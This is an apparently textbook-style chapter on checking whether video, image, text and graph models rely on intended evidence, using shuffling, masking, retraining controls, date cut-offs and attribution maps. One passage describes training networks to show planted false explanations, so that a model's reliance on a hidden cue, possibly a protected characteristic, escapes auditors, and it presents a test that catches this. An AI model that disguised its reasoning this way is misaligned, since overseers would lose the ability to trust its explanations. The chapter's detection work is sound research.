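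Sometimes a network's design disables the later layers that are supposed to compare moments in a video. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type of video network in which each of five layers halves the number of time steps. An eight-frame clip shrinks to a single time step before it reaches those later layers, so they have nothing to compare. When the researchers stopped three of the five layers from merging time steps, accuracy on 32-frame clips rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

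### Six tests on the frames

| Test | What the model receives | Result that points to temporal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | One frame from the clip | Accuracy falls well below the full-clip score |
| Frozen clip | One frame, repeated to the usual length | Accuracy falls in the same way |
| Shuffled order | Every frame, in random order | Accuracy falls, even compared with a model trained on shuffled clips |
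| Reversed order | Every frame, last to first | "Opening" becomes "closing", while "clapping" stays "clapping" |
| Masked early frames | The end of the clip | Accuracy falls steadily as the mask grows |
| Masked last frame | Everything except the end | Accuracy stays high, because the model can use earlier frames |

Testing on a single frame removes motion, but it also removes any objects that appear only in the other frames, so accuracy may fall only because something the model needs is missing. The frozen clip has the same weakness, but it suits networks that require a minimum number of frames. Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps every frame and removes only the order.

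A model that uses order should give a specific new answer when a clip is reversed, so this test is harder to pass by accident. Reversal also keeps motion smooth, although some reversed clips look impossible, such as water rising from a glass into a jug. The two masking tests check which part of the clip the model uses. A model can pass both by collecting objects from many frames without using the order of the frames, so these tests need to be combined with shuffling or reversal.

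### Shuffling video for people

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues introduced the human version of the shuffling test to find actions that people cannot recognise without temporal order. Perceptual researchers had shuffled video before, but not for this purpose. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues decided against shuffling clips for a network and seeing which actions it then got wrong, because shuffling would barely reduce the accuracy of a network that uses order poorly, even on actions that require order.

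People who watch shuffled frames still try to connect them into a movement. To prevent this, the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, with the other half black, so that the clip looked like a slide show. Viewers chose among 5 to 15 similar actions. For a barbecue clip, the other options were also kinds of cooking.

An action counted as temporal if viewers recognised it in more than 70% of the ordered clips and shuffling the frames lowered their accuracy by a set margin. This was 40 points for Kinetics and 60 for Something-Something, a collection designed so that the objects in a clip don't reveal the action. The researchers also included actions that viewers often gave as wrong answers, since "opening" is only a hard case if "closing" is an option. The final set contained 50 of the 574 actions in the two collections, including styles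 of skiing and dancing and facial actions such as sneezing and yawning. Even in Something-Something, viewers could identify many of the actions from shuffled frames.

The test establishes what people need, but a network may still find a static cue that people overlook. A good score on these 50 actions therefore does not prove that the network uses order.

### The retraining control

A fall in accuracy on shuffled clips may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost order, as with any edited input. For frame order, there is a direct way to separate the two. The experimenter trains a second copy of the network on shuffled clips and tests it on shuffled clips:

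value of order = accuracy (trained and tested on ordered clips) − accuracy (trained and tested on shuffled clips).

Suppose a network trained on ordered clips scores 90% on ordered clips and 50% on shuffled ones. If a copy trained on shuffled clips scores 85% on such clips, order adds only about 5 points, and most of the 40-point fall came from unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of order.

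For *Are you Struggling?*, Feng, Wray and colleagues (2024) filmed people assembling plumbing pipes and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, added existing footage of people pitching a tent, and cut everything into ten-second clips. Networks then classified each clip by whether the person was struggling. The figures below are for one of these networks, SlowFast.

| Activity | Ordered clips | Shuffled at test only | Trained and tested on shuffled | Always giving the commoner label |
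|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes | 78.0% | 54.6% | 76.2% | 62.6% |
| Tent | 69.6% | 46.3% | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| Tower | 88.2% | 48.3% | 81.2% | 79.7% |

On the pipes, shuffling the frames at test time lowered the network's score by 23.4 points, but retraining on shuffled frames recovered 21.6 of them, leaving a loss of 1.8 points. The network may have learned important dependencies between frames, as Feng and colleagues took the large drop to suggest, but the retrained copy did almost as well without them.

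In the second column, SlowFast scored lower on all three activities than it would have by always giving the more common label. A network that had only lost its evidence could still reach that level, so the low scores are another clue that the network was confused. Shuffling makes everyone's hands appear to jerk, and jerky movement is one of the signs of struggle, so the network may have mistaken competent people for struggling ones.

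On the tower, by contrast, order added 7 points, and the network retrained without it was only 1.5 points better than always giving the more common label. Most of SlowFast's advantage over that baseline therefore depended on order. The ordered version scored higher on all four of the study's train-test splits for the tower and for the pipes, but on only two of the four for the tent, where its 1.7-point advantage could easily be noise.

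Feng and colleagues also trained and tested SlowFast on clips frozen on a single frame. On the pipes, its accuracy was about 63%, barely better than always giving the more common label. Using many different frames raised accuracy by about 13 points, and putting them in the right order added less than 2. A single-frame test alone would have suggested that the network relied on motion, although it could get most of the benefit from unordered frames.

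The control measures how much order helps with the task, which is slightly different from how much the original network relied on it. The retrained copy may have learned static cues that the original never did because cues that depend on order were easier to learn. It may also have recovered some of the order, since neighbouring frames look alike. If the difference is small, the task can be done nearly as well on shuffled clips, and the original network's drop at test time doesn't measure how much order helps.

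### TimeBlind

A benchmark can also make static cues useless by design. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 minimal pairs of short videos with the same people, objects and background. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers flip between the videos. In another pair, a girl speeds up in one video and slows down in the other, and the questions are whether she gradually speeds up and whether she gradually slows down.

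Each instance therefore has four answers, and the strictest score counts an instance only if all four are right:

instance accuracy = instances with four correct answers / all instances.

Random guessing between two options gets all four right 6.3% of the time. Human viewers scored 98.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the more than 20 models tested, at 48.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 was close behind, and Li and colleagues ran it on three reduced versions of the test.

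| What GPT-5 received | Single answers correct | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered frames | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| The question alone | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| (Random guessing) | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The three reduced scores are below the 6.3% instance accuracy expected from random guessing because a model that ignores the video gives the same answer to a question both times. Such a model gets half of the single answers right but never gets every answer in an instance right, so its instance accuracy should be near zero.

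These results rule out the wording of the question and the content of a single frame as explanations for GPT-5's 46.3%. The shuffled result is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires an understanding of sequence, but some of the pairs differ even when the frames are out of order. A shaken cup changes position between frames and a still one doesn't, so a careful viewer could tell them apart without knowing the order. GPT-5 was at chance overall, which suggests that shuffling also interfered with its use of the differences that remained. Retraining a copy of GPT-5 from scratch would settle the matter, but outsiders can't do that.

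Missing frames explain some of the models' errors when the frames were in order. The models received one frame per second from videos that lasted 8.5 seconds on average, so a quick movement could fall between frames. At five frames per second, GPT-5's score rose to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 56.2%, but most of the gap to human viewers remained. Both scores fell at ten frames per second.

### Hiding frames from a detector

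Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues tested detectors, which locate things in an image as well as name them. One task was to find instruments and actions in videos of kidney transplants, and the other was to mark the joints of dairy cows in farm footage. Each clip lasted about two seconds, and the annotators marked only its last frame. The researchers compared a "stacked" network, which treats all the frames as layers of one picture, with a "3D" network, which has filters that span neighbouring frames.

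Four of their eight probes hide frames, either the early ones, alternate ones, the last one, or all but the last, and replace them with a uniform field in the dataset's average colour. Two more shuffle all the frames, or all but the last. Of the remaining two, one duplicates frames and the other blurs the middle of the clip. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the right things in the right places.

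| Frames available | Surgery, stacked | Surgery, 3D | Cows, stacked | Cows, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| First half hidden | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.337 | 0.540 |
| Last frame hidden | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Only the last frame | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| All shuffled | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| All but the last shuffled | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |

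With every frame in place, the two networks are almost equally accurate, so the top row doesn't show that they work differently. On the surgical films, both rely mainly on the last frame. They keep most of their accuracy with only that frame, and shuffling the others makes almost no difference. The 3D network's filters add little on these films.

On the cows, the 3D network still scores 0.880 without the last frame, while the stacked network drops to 0.246. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the 3D network reconstructs the pose from earlier frames. But the frames are only about a tenth of a second apart, and a cow hardly moves in that time, so the network could do well by using the pose in the second-to-last frame. That would show that it uses earlier evidence, but not necessarily motion. Shuffling all but the last frame gives better evidence for motion. It lowered the 3D network's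 score by 0.291 and the stacked network's by 0.144. Blurring the middle 60% of the clip lowered the 3D network's score to 0.372 and left the stacked network's at 0.943.

The stacked network's score of zero on the cows shows why these probes also need a retraining control. The network had to mark the pose in the last frame, which was fully visible, and a detector trained on single images would presumably find at least some of the joints. The information missing from the other 19 frames therefore can't explain a complete failure, so the blank frames probably disrupted the network. Comparing two networks on the same altered clips doesn't remove this problem, because blank frames may disrupt one design more than the other.

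### Guessing where a moment usually falls

In video search, a model receives a long video and a sentence such as "a person undresses" and has to return the start and end of that moment. The usual score is based on the overlap between the predicted interval and the correct one:

IoU = length of the overlap / length of the two intervals combined.

A prediction typically counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the correct moment runs from 0 to 6.6 seconds, a model that always predicts the first ten seconds has an IoU of 0.66 and is marked correct without using the video. Such guesses often succeed because particular actions tend to occur at particular points in the videos. Otani and colleagues raised the problem in 2020. *Can Shuffling Video Benefit Temporal Bias Problem* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that, given the word "awaken", returns the position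 where awakenings usually fell in its training data.

One test of models that locate a moment in a video is to cut each video into short segments and reorder them, while keeping the original start and end times as the correct answer. A model that uses the video to find the moment should then do badly, because the moment has moved. On ActivityNet Captions, a standard collection of YouTube videos, all the earlier models tested scored about the same as they had on the original videos. Unfamiliar input could explain a drop in scores but not stable ones, so these models were scoring well without using the picture. On a second collection, Charades-STA, all but two of the earlier models lost a lot of accuracy, so the same kind of model may use the video in one collection and ignore it in another.

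Another test leaves the videos intact and selects cases in which the moment falls in an unusual place. On ActivityNet Captions, a model called VSLNet was correct (IoU of at least 0.5) in 47.8% of cases with usual positions and 20.0% of cases with unusual ones. Hao and colleagues trained their own model to give matching results for a video and a rearranged copy, and to tell the two apart. It scored 48.1% and 24.6%, so it was still only about half as accurate on unusual positions. Simply adding rearranged videos to the training data of their basic model changed its score on unusual positions by less than one percentage point on either collection.

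### Cutting off evidence by date

Forecasting, fact-checking and clinical models each make a decision at a particular time. When a developer tests them on past cases, any information from after that time is a shortcut that won't be available in real use. For example, a forecasting model that finds last year's election results on the web will predict those elections perfectly, but looking up results won't help it predict the next election.

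To prevent this, the tester sets a decision time t for every case and admits an item of evidence only if

a ≤ t,

where a is the time at which the item became available to whoever had to decide. It is easy to use the wrong date. Suppose that a nurse draws blood at 8 in the morning and the result reaches the ward at 6 in the evening. A model that makes its prediction at noon should not have the result, but a hospital database may file it under the time of the draw. Diagnosis codes are worse, because staff often assign them after the patient has gone home and the database links them to the whole stay.

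A news page may keep its original date after an editor has added the outcome, so the tester needs a copy saved before t. Even an unedited article can appear next to links to newer stories whose headlines reveal the outcome. For a fact-checking model, the most damaging document is a professional fact-check of the same claim, which was published after the claim and often states the verdict in its title.

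Even with a perfect filter on documents, information about the outcome can leak in other ways, such as through the choice of cases. If someone writes a question today about whether an obscure minister would resign before last June, the question probably exists because something happened to that minister. Using questions written before the outcome avoids this problem.

A language model may also have been trained on text that reports the outcome, and removing documents from its input does not remove that information from the model. If the judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested had memorized the published fact-checks, no cut-off on the passages they received could have prevented them from using those fact-checks.

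In medicine, an item can pass the date filter and still defeat the purpose of the model. Physicians who suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, order antibiotics before they confirm the diagnosis. A model that uses the order will predict sepsis well, but its prediction relies on the physician's existing suspicion. If the model is meant to warn physicians who don't yet suspect sepsis, t has to be earlier than the order.

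### Estimating the effect of a leak

If a share s of the test cases contains a leak, the overall score mixes two different abilities:

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on clean cases + s × accuracy on leaked cases.

Mixing clean and leaked cases can rank the wrong system first. Suppose that 30% of the cases leak the answer. Forecaster A is right on 70% of the clean cases and 80% of the leaked ones, and forecaster B is right on 65% and 98%. Overall, A scores 73.0% and B scores 74.9%. B scores higher because it is better at finding the answer in its documents, but A is the better forecaster. Reporting the clean cases separately fixes the comparison if the tester has found all the leaks.

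Memory needs a different check because nobody can mark the cases a model remembers. One option is to compare the model's accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data. Later events may be harder to predict, so a second model whose training data extend past both periods can serve as a control. If the first model falls from 90% to 70% and the second from 90% to 88%, the difficulty of the later events accounts for about 2 points of the first model's fall and memory for up to 18. This estimate assumes that the two models are otherwise similar and that neither received newer material in a later round of training.

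A tester can also plant a document that is dated after t and reports a false outcome, then instruct the forecaster to use only what was known at t. If this document moves the forecasts towards the false outcome more than an irrelevant document of the same length does, the forecaster is using material it should ignore. Checking whether its probabilities are consistent with one another would not reveal this, since a forecaster that has seen the results can still give consistent probabilities. Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid leaked outcomes, but the tester has to wait for the answers.

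## Locating the evidence in the input

In the tests described so far, an experimenter must choose a piece of evidence before removing or altering it. *Attribution* methods avoid that choice by scoring every pixel or word for its contribution to the classification. For images, they usually display the scores as a heat map. Heat maps can reveal cues that nobody had thought to test, as they did with the metal token in the pneumonia scans.

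### Dividing the credit among the features

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats a classifier as a function F that turns an input x, with features x_1 to x_n, into a number such as the probability of pneumonia. It measures each feature's contribution relative to a *baseline* x′, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image.

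The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly, fails as a score where the output has levelled off. Suppose F has a single feature x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's score is zero, even though nothing else could have raised the output.

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

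IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Now let F be the smaller of two features, min(x_1, x_2), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Along the line the features are α and 3α, so x_1 is always the smaller. The gradient is 1 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, which gives

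IG_1 = 1 × 1 = 1, IG_2 = 3 × 0 = 0.

But the output would also drop to 0 if x_2 did. A rival method, based on Shapley values from game theory, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the rise in output at each switch. Whichever feature is switched second produces the whole rise, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet a set of reasonable requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four different sets of requirements that do single it out.

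The baseline also affects the map. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a chest X-ray therefore always score zero, even though a collapsed lung appears as a dark area of air.

### Grouping the maps

Maps of this kind exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared the classifier with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and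 rider, while the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures, where a line of text named the source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The maps only suggested that the classifier used the tag, so the researchers edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

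Going through thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
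5. Have a person inspect those groups.

For the horses, this produced four groups of maps. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the other two it relied on the tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. This split suggests that the procedure sorts maps by where the relevance lies, so it would probably work less well for a cue whose position varies from picture to picture.

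The procedure also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They looked again because of the eigenvalue gaps for "aeroplane", and found that changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

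A cue can be visible in a map and still go unrecognised. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, call this investigator bias, because spotting the cue depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the subject. Clustering reduces the number of maps to examine, but somebody still has to decide whether a hurdle is fair evidence of a horse. A map also shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights the horse, the classifier may have used the animal's shape, colour or coat texture.

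### Marking a highlight

An experimenter can score many highlights at once by comparing them with the parts of the input that people have marked, or by deleting them and seeing how the verdict changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, uses both approaches.

The IoU score, taken from video search, measures the overlap between the words the model highlights and the words a person marks. It divides the number of words in both highlights by the number in either. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the person marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model highlighted. Recall is only meaningful if the annotators marked all the evidence, and they often marked just enough to justify the label.

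For deletion, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives its own verdict y on the full input x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the highlight),

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | the highlight alone).

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model misses it when it is gone, and a sufficiency near zero, because the model can manage with nothing else. (The second name is confusing, since a *low* number means that the highlight suffices.)

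A model might call the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and moving" positive with probability 0.90, and a human annotator might mark "superb and moving" as the evidence. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Model's highlight | Overlap with the annotator | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
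| "superb and moving" | 3/3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| "superb" | 1/3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| "acting" | 0/4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The middle row shows why one deletion score isn't enough. "Superb" is sufficient for the prediction by itself, but deleting it hardly changes the prediction because "moving" is enough to support the same one. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the highlight is wrong or that the input contains other evidence for the same prediction.

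DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words: the gradient; attention, the weights with which a network combines its representations of the words; and LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On each dataset, all three explained the same network, so any difference came from the scoring method. Attention agreed best with human annotators on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.280 and 0.187 for LIME. The words people would have highlighted were often not the ones the network depended on most. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness, which is measured by deleting words, because LIME also works by altering the input and observing the output.

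Deleting words or pixels also produces unfamiliar inputs, as editing X-rays and shuffling films did. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining, the same remedy as for films. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every picture in a dataset and trained a new model on what remained. If the scores are good, the new model's accuracy should fall sharply, but many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores.

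*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this verdict was too harsh. Some pixels get negative scores because they support a rival class more strongly, even though they also carry information about the correct one. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these in place, and the retrained model learns from them. It can also learn from redundant pixels that the original model ignored. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest, which tests whether the scores identify what the model used without requiring them to identify everything it could have used. They also suggest retraining only the final layer, to stay closer to the original model.

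### Comparing maps with radiologists' boxes

Overlap with human annotation matters most in medicine, because hospital staff see these maps when deciding whether to trust a system. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) made 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks and compared them with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings. Even when the prediction was correct, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the boxes.

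How bad that result is depends on the size of the boxes. A map with no information spreads its attribution evenly, so a box that covers 5% of the picture would receive 5% of the attribution, and 15% would be three times that baseline. Overlap also did not indicate a correct prediction. When a network predicted the wrong disease, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality, more than chance would explain.

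In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared radiologists with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of a network's later layers. They counted a hit when the map's highest point fell inside a radiologist's outline of the finding. The hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, had a hit rate of 88.8%. They hit the outlines too often for the outlines to have been very arbitrary, so most of the gap must come from the networks or the maps.

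The maps themselves may be unreliable. In the convolutional network, Grad-CAM worked on a grid of 10 by 10 cells stretched over 320 by 320 pixels, so it could not place a small finding precisely. Its hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) likewise reports the largest gap between Grad-CAM and humans for small findings and complicated shapes. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's results for how far the attribution was concentrated on the chest correlated at only 0.08 to 0.22 with those of two other methods, which correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. All three methods were applied to the same network, so a low hit rate for Grad-CAM is weak evidence about what that network used. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues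 compared 11 attribution methods and found that their ranking varied with the type of network.

An attribution map can also highlight something the model never learned. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify shapes and then, only at test time, added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of one class. The maps from several attribution methods shifted towards the pixel. Tan and colleagues count this as the methods' error, because the model could not have learned the association. But a model may respond to a bright pixel it has never seen, in which case the map would be right to highlight it. Deleting the pixel and checking whether the output changes would distinguish the two cases.

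The annotation may also be at fault. A radiologist's box surrounds the disease, but legitimate evidence can lie outside it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly photograph in which the attribution also covered the leaf. They turned to mathematical requirements because they could not devise an experiment that distinguished errors in the model from errors in the attribution map or from the effects of editing the picture.

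Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether an attribution map can warn of an individual mistake. They divided the share of attribution that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image, so a ratio of 1 means an even spread. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses. When one correct and one incorrect diagnosis are picked at random, the correct one has the higher ratio 48% of the time at the training hospital and 62% of the time in Hanoi; chance would give 50%. The network's confidence is higher for the correct one 65% and 69% of the time, respectively. The ratio would reveal a network that relied on a token outside the chest, but most false alarms came from something in the chest that resembled disease, and in those cases a map that highlights the chest also looks right.

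### Finding the evidence and reading it

A language model can quote the passage that supports its answer, which makes the quote easy to check. When the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to find the right passage or found it and misread it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) separates these errors by giving GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the passages that human annotators had marked. If the model then answers correctly, it had failed to find the evidence. Otherwise, it misread the evidence or the recorded label is wrong. The figures below show GPT-4's accuracy on samples of 300 items.

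| Task | Model quotes its own evidence, then answers | Marked evidence supplied with the document | Marked evidence alone | Document with the marked evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 86.1% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 83.3% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| Personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 74.3% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 53.3% |

Removing the evidence lowered scores by about 20 points on each task, so GPT-4 was using the marked passages. On the scientific claims, supplying those passages cut the error rate from 16.7% to 5.3%, which suggests that most errors came from failing to find the right evidence. Elbakian and Carton likewise conclude that most misses of marked evidence were not caused by the models' inability to interpret it. They most often linked misses to redundant evidence in the document, which they consider a hopeful sign.

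By contrast, supplying the evidence in MultiRC, the reading-comprehension dataset, reduced the error rate only from 13.9% to 11.3%, so most errors remained even when the model had the right sentences. This may be the fairest of the three comparisons, because every MultiRC question has marked sentences and supplying them reveals nothing beyond their content. In WikiAttack, annotators marked passages only in comments that contained an attack, so the presence of a marked passage revealed the answer. For scientific claims, the absence of marked evidence may also have revealed the answer when the document held none.

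Elbakian and Carton also found that when models answered wrongly, they had more often quoted irrelevant passages than missed relevant ones. On WikiAttack, GPT-4 quoted 92% of the marked text when its answer was wrong, but only 18% of the text it quoted was marked, compared with 85% when its answer was right. The scoring accounts for part of this gap, because a model that calls a harmless comment an attack has to quote something, and nothing in that comment is marked, though quoting a harmless phrase as an attack is arguably a misreading too.

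On two further datasets with longer documents, a different version of GPT-4 returned no genuine quotation in 40% and 15% of cases. A genuine, relevant quotation shows that the document contains support for the answer, but the model may have reached the answer some other way.

### Randomising the model

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. An experimenter can test this by making maps of the same picture before and after the replacement and computing the correlation between them. Adebayo and colleagues ran such checks in 2018 and, according to Tan and colleagues, many attribution methods gave the same maps after randomisation.

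The formula for integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by x_i − x′_i, which doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline, this factor is the brightness of the pixel. Bright ribs can therefore stand out in a map even if the gradients are noise, and a physician would see a plausible picture of a chest.

Zain and colleagues measured correlations of 0.512, 0.263 and −0.164 for their three networks, and judged that the first, a DenseNet-121, narrowly failed. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the same design passed easily, with a correlation of 0.030 after they randomised its final layer. The two studies trained their networks separately and used different attribution methods, so each result applies to a particular combination of network and method. Passing the test proves little, because the maps in the second study depended on what the network had learned but still didn't distinguish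 its correct diagnoses from its mistakes at the training hospital.

### Explanations built into the network

Some networks are designed to explain their own predictions. An extractor selects a piece of the input, and a classifier uses only that piece to predict the class. DeYoung and colleagues regarded text models of this kind as inherently faithful, because the words the classifier received are known. But the extractor processes the whole input, so it can determine the class itself and encode it in its choice of words.

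Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show this for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule. In their simplest example, a graph contains red and blue nodes, and the correct label is "positive" if there are more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then predicts "positive" when it receives the violet node and "negative" when it receives the green one. The network is always right, but the node it gives as its explanation is always irrelevant to the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the best possible score this way.

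Such an explanation can score well on both deletion measures. For example, the network labels a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones "negative" and gives the green node as its explanation. If only the green node remains, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same, giving a perfect sufficiency of 0. Without the green node, the classifier doesn't receive the node it needs and outputs 0.5. The probability of "negative" therefore drops from 1 to 0.5, so the comprehensiveness also looks good.

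Azzolin and colleagues also planted false explanations. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for highlighting nodes they chose, such as background pixels in pictures of digits or punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than about two points compared with normal training. A company could use the same method to hide a network's reliance on a protected characteristic.

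Their proposed check, the *extension sufficiency test*, keeps the explanation R and tries many different subsets of the rest of the graph G:

EST(R, G) = max over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′)),

where f is the whole network and d is the distance between two outputs. If R really is sufficient, no subset should change the verdict. In the example, the experimenter can keep the green and violet nodes and the two blue ones and drop the three red ones. Blue is now ahead and the verdict flips to "positive", although the supposed reason for "negative" is still there.

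With 50 subsets per graph, the new test rejected 48% to 49% of the planted explanations in the colour example and 94% to 100% in the digits and molecules. An older test, which swaps the rest of the graph for part of another graph, did just as well on digits and molecules but rejected at most 3% in the colour example. Degenerate explanations also arose without being planted, in networks that the researchers had tuned to prefer small explanations. One of these networks classified digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting the background, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

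The test can reject a faithful explanation if the network behaves oddly on a partial graph, a risk that Azzolin and colleagues accept to miss fewer unfaithful ones. It also can't detect irrelevant material added to a sufficient explanation. One network returned the entire graph as its explanation for every film review, and the test rejected none of these explanations.

### Training a model to use the right region

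Attribution can also be part of training. In 2017 Ross and colleagues added a "right for the right reasons" term to the quantity that training minimises, which, as Anders and colleagues describe it, penalises high attribution in undesired regions. In a simple form,

loss = classification error + λ × Σ_i m_i a_i²,

where a_i is the attribution of pixel i, m_i is 1 in the forbidden region and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the horse photographs, the forbidden region would be the corner with the tag.

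Somebody has to supply the regions, which takes a lot of work for a large dataset. More recent versions use a vision-language teacher, a model trained on pictures and text that can mark the part of a picture matching a word such as "bird". Training then penalizes the student for attribution outside that part. However, the teacher may have its own shortcuts. If it has learned from captioned photographs to associate water birds with water, its mark for "water bird" may include some of the lake, and the penalty won't discourage the student from using that part of the background.

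After such training, better-looking maps are weak evidence, because the training rewarded them directly. Azzolin and colleagues used a similar term in the training objective to plant their false explanations. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model's maps can be made almost arbitrary without changing its predictions, and conclude that a penalty of this kind can't guarantee that the model has stopped using the cue. In the one-feature example, a penalty on the gradient vanishes at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, although the feature still decides the output.

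Better accuracy on cases where the cue and the label disagree, such as horses without tags or land birds by a lake, is stronger evidence because it measures the model's predictions directly. It shows that the model depends less on that cue, but not that it uses the intended evidence, since another shortcut may lie inside the permitted region. The gain may also come from the penalty itself rather than the choice of region, because any extra penalty can make a model less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Training a second copy with randomly placed regions of the same size would measure that effect.

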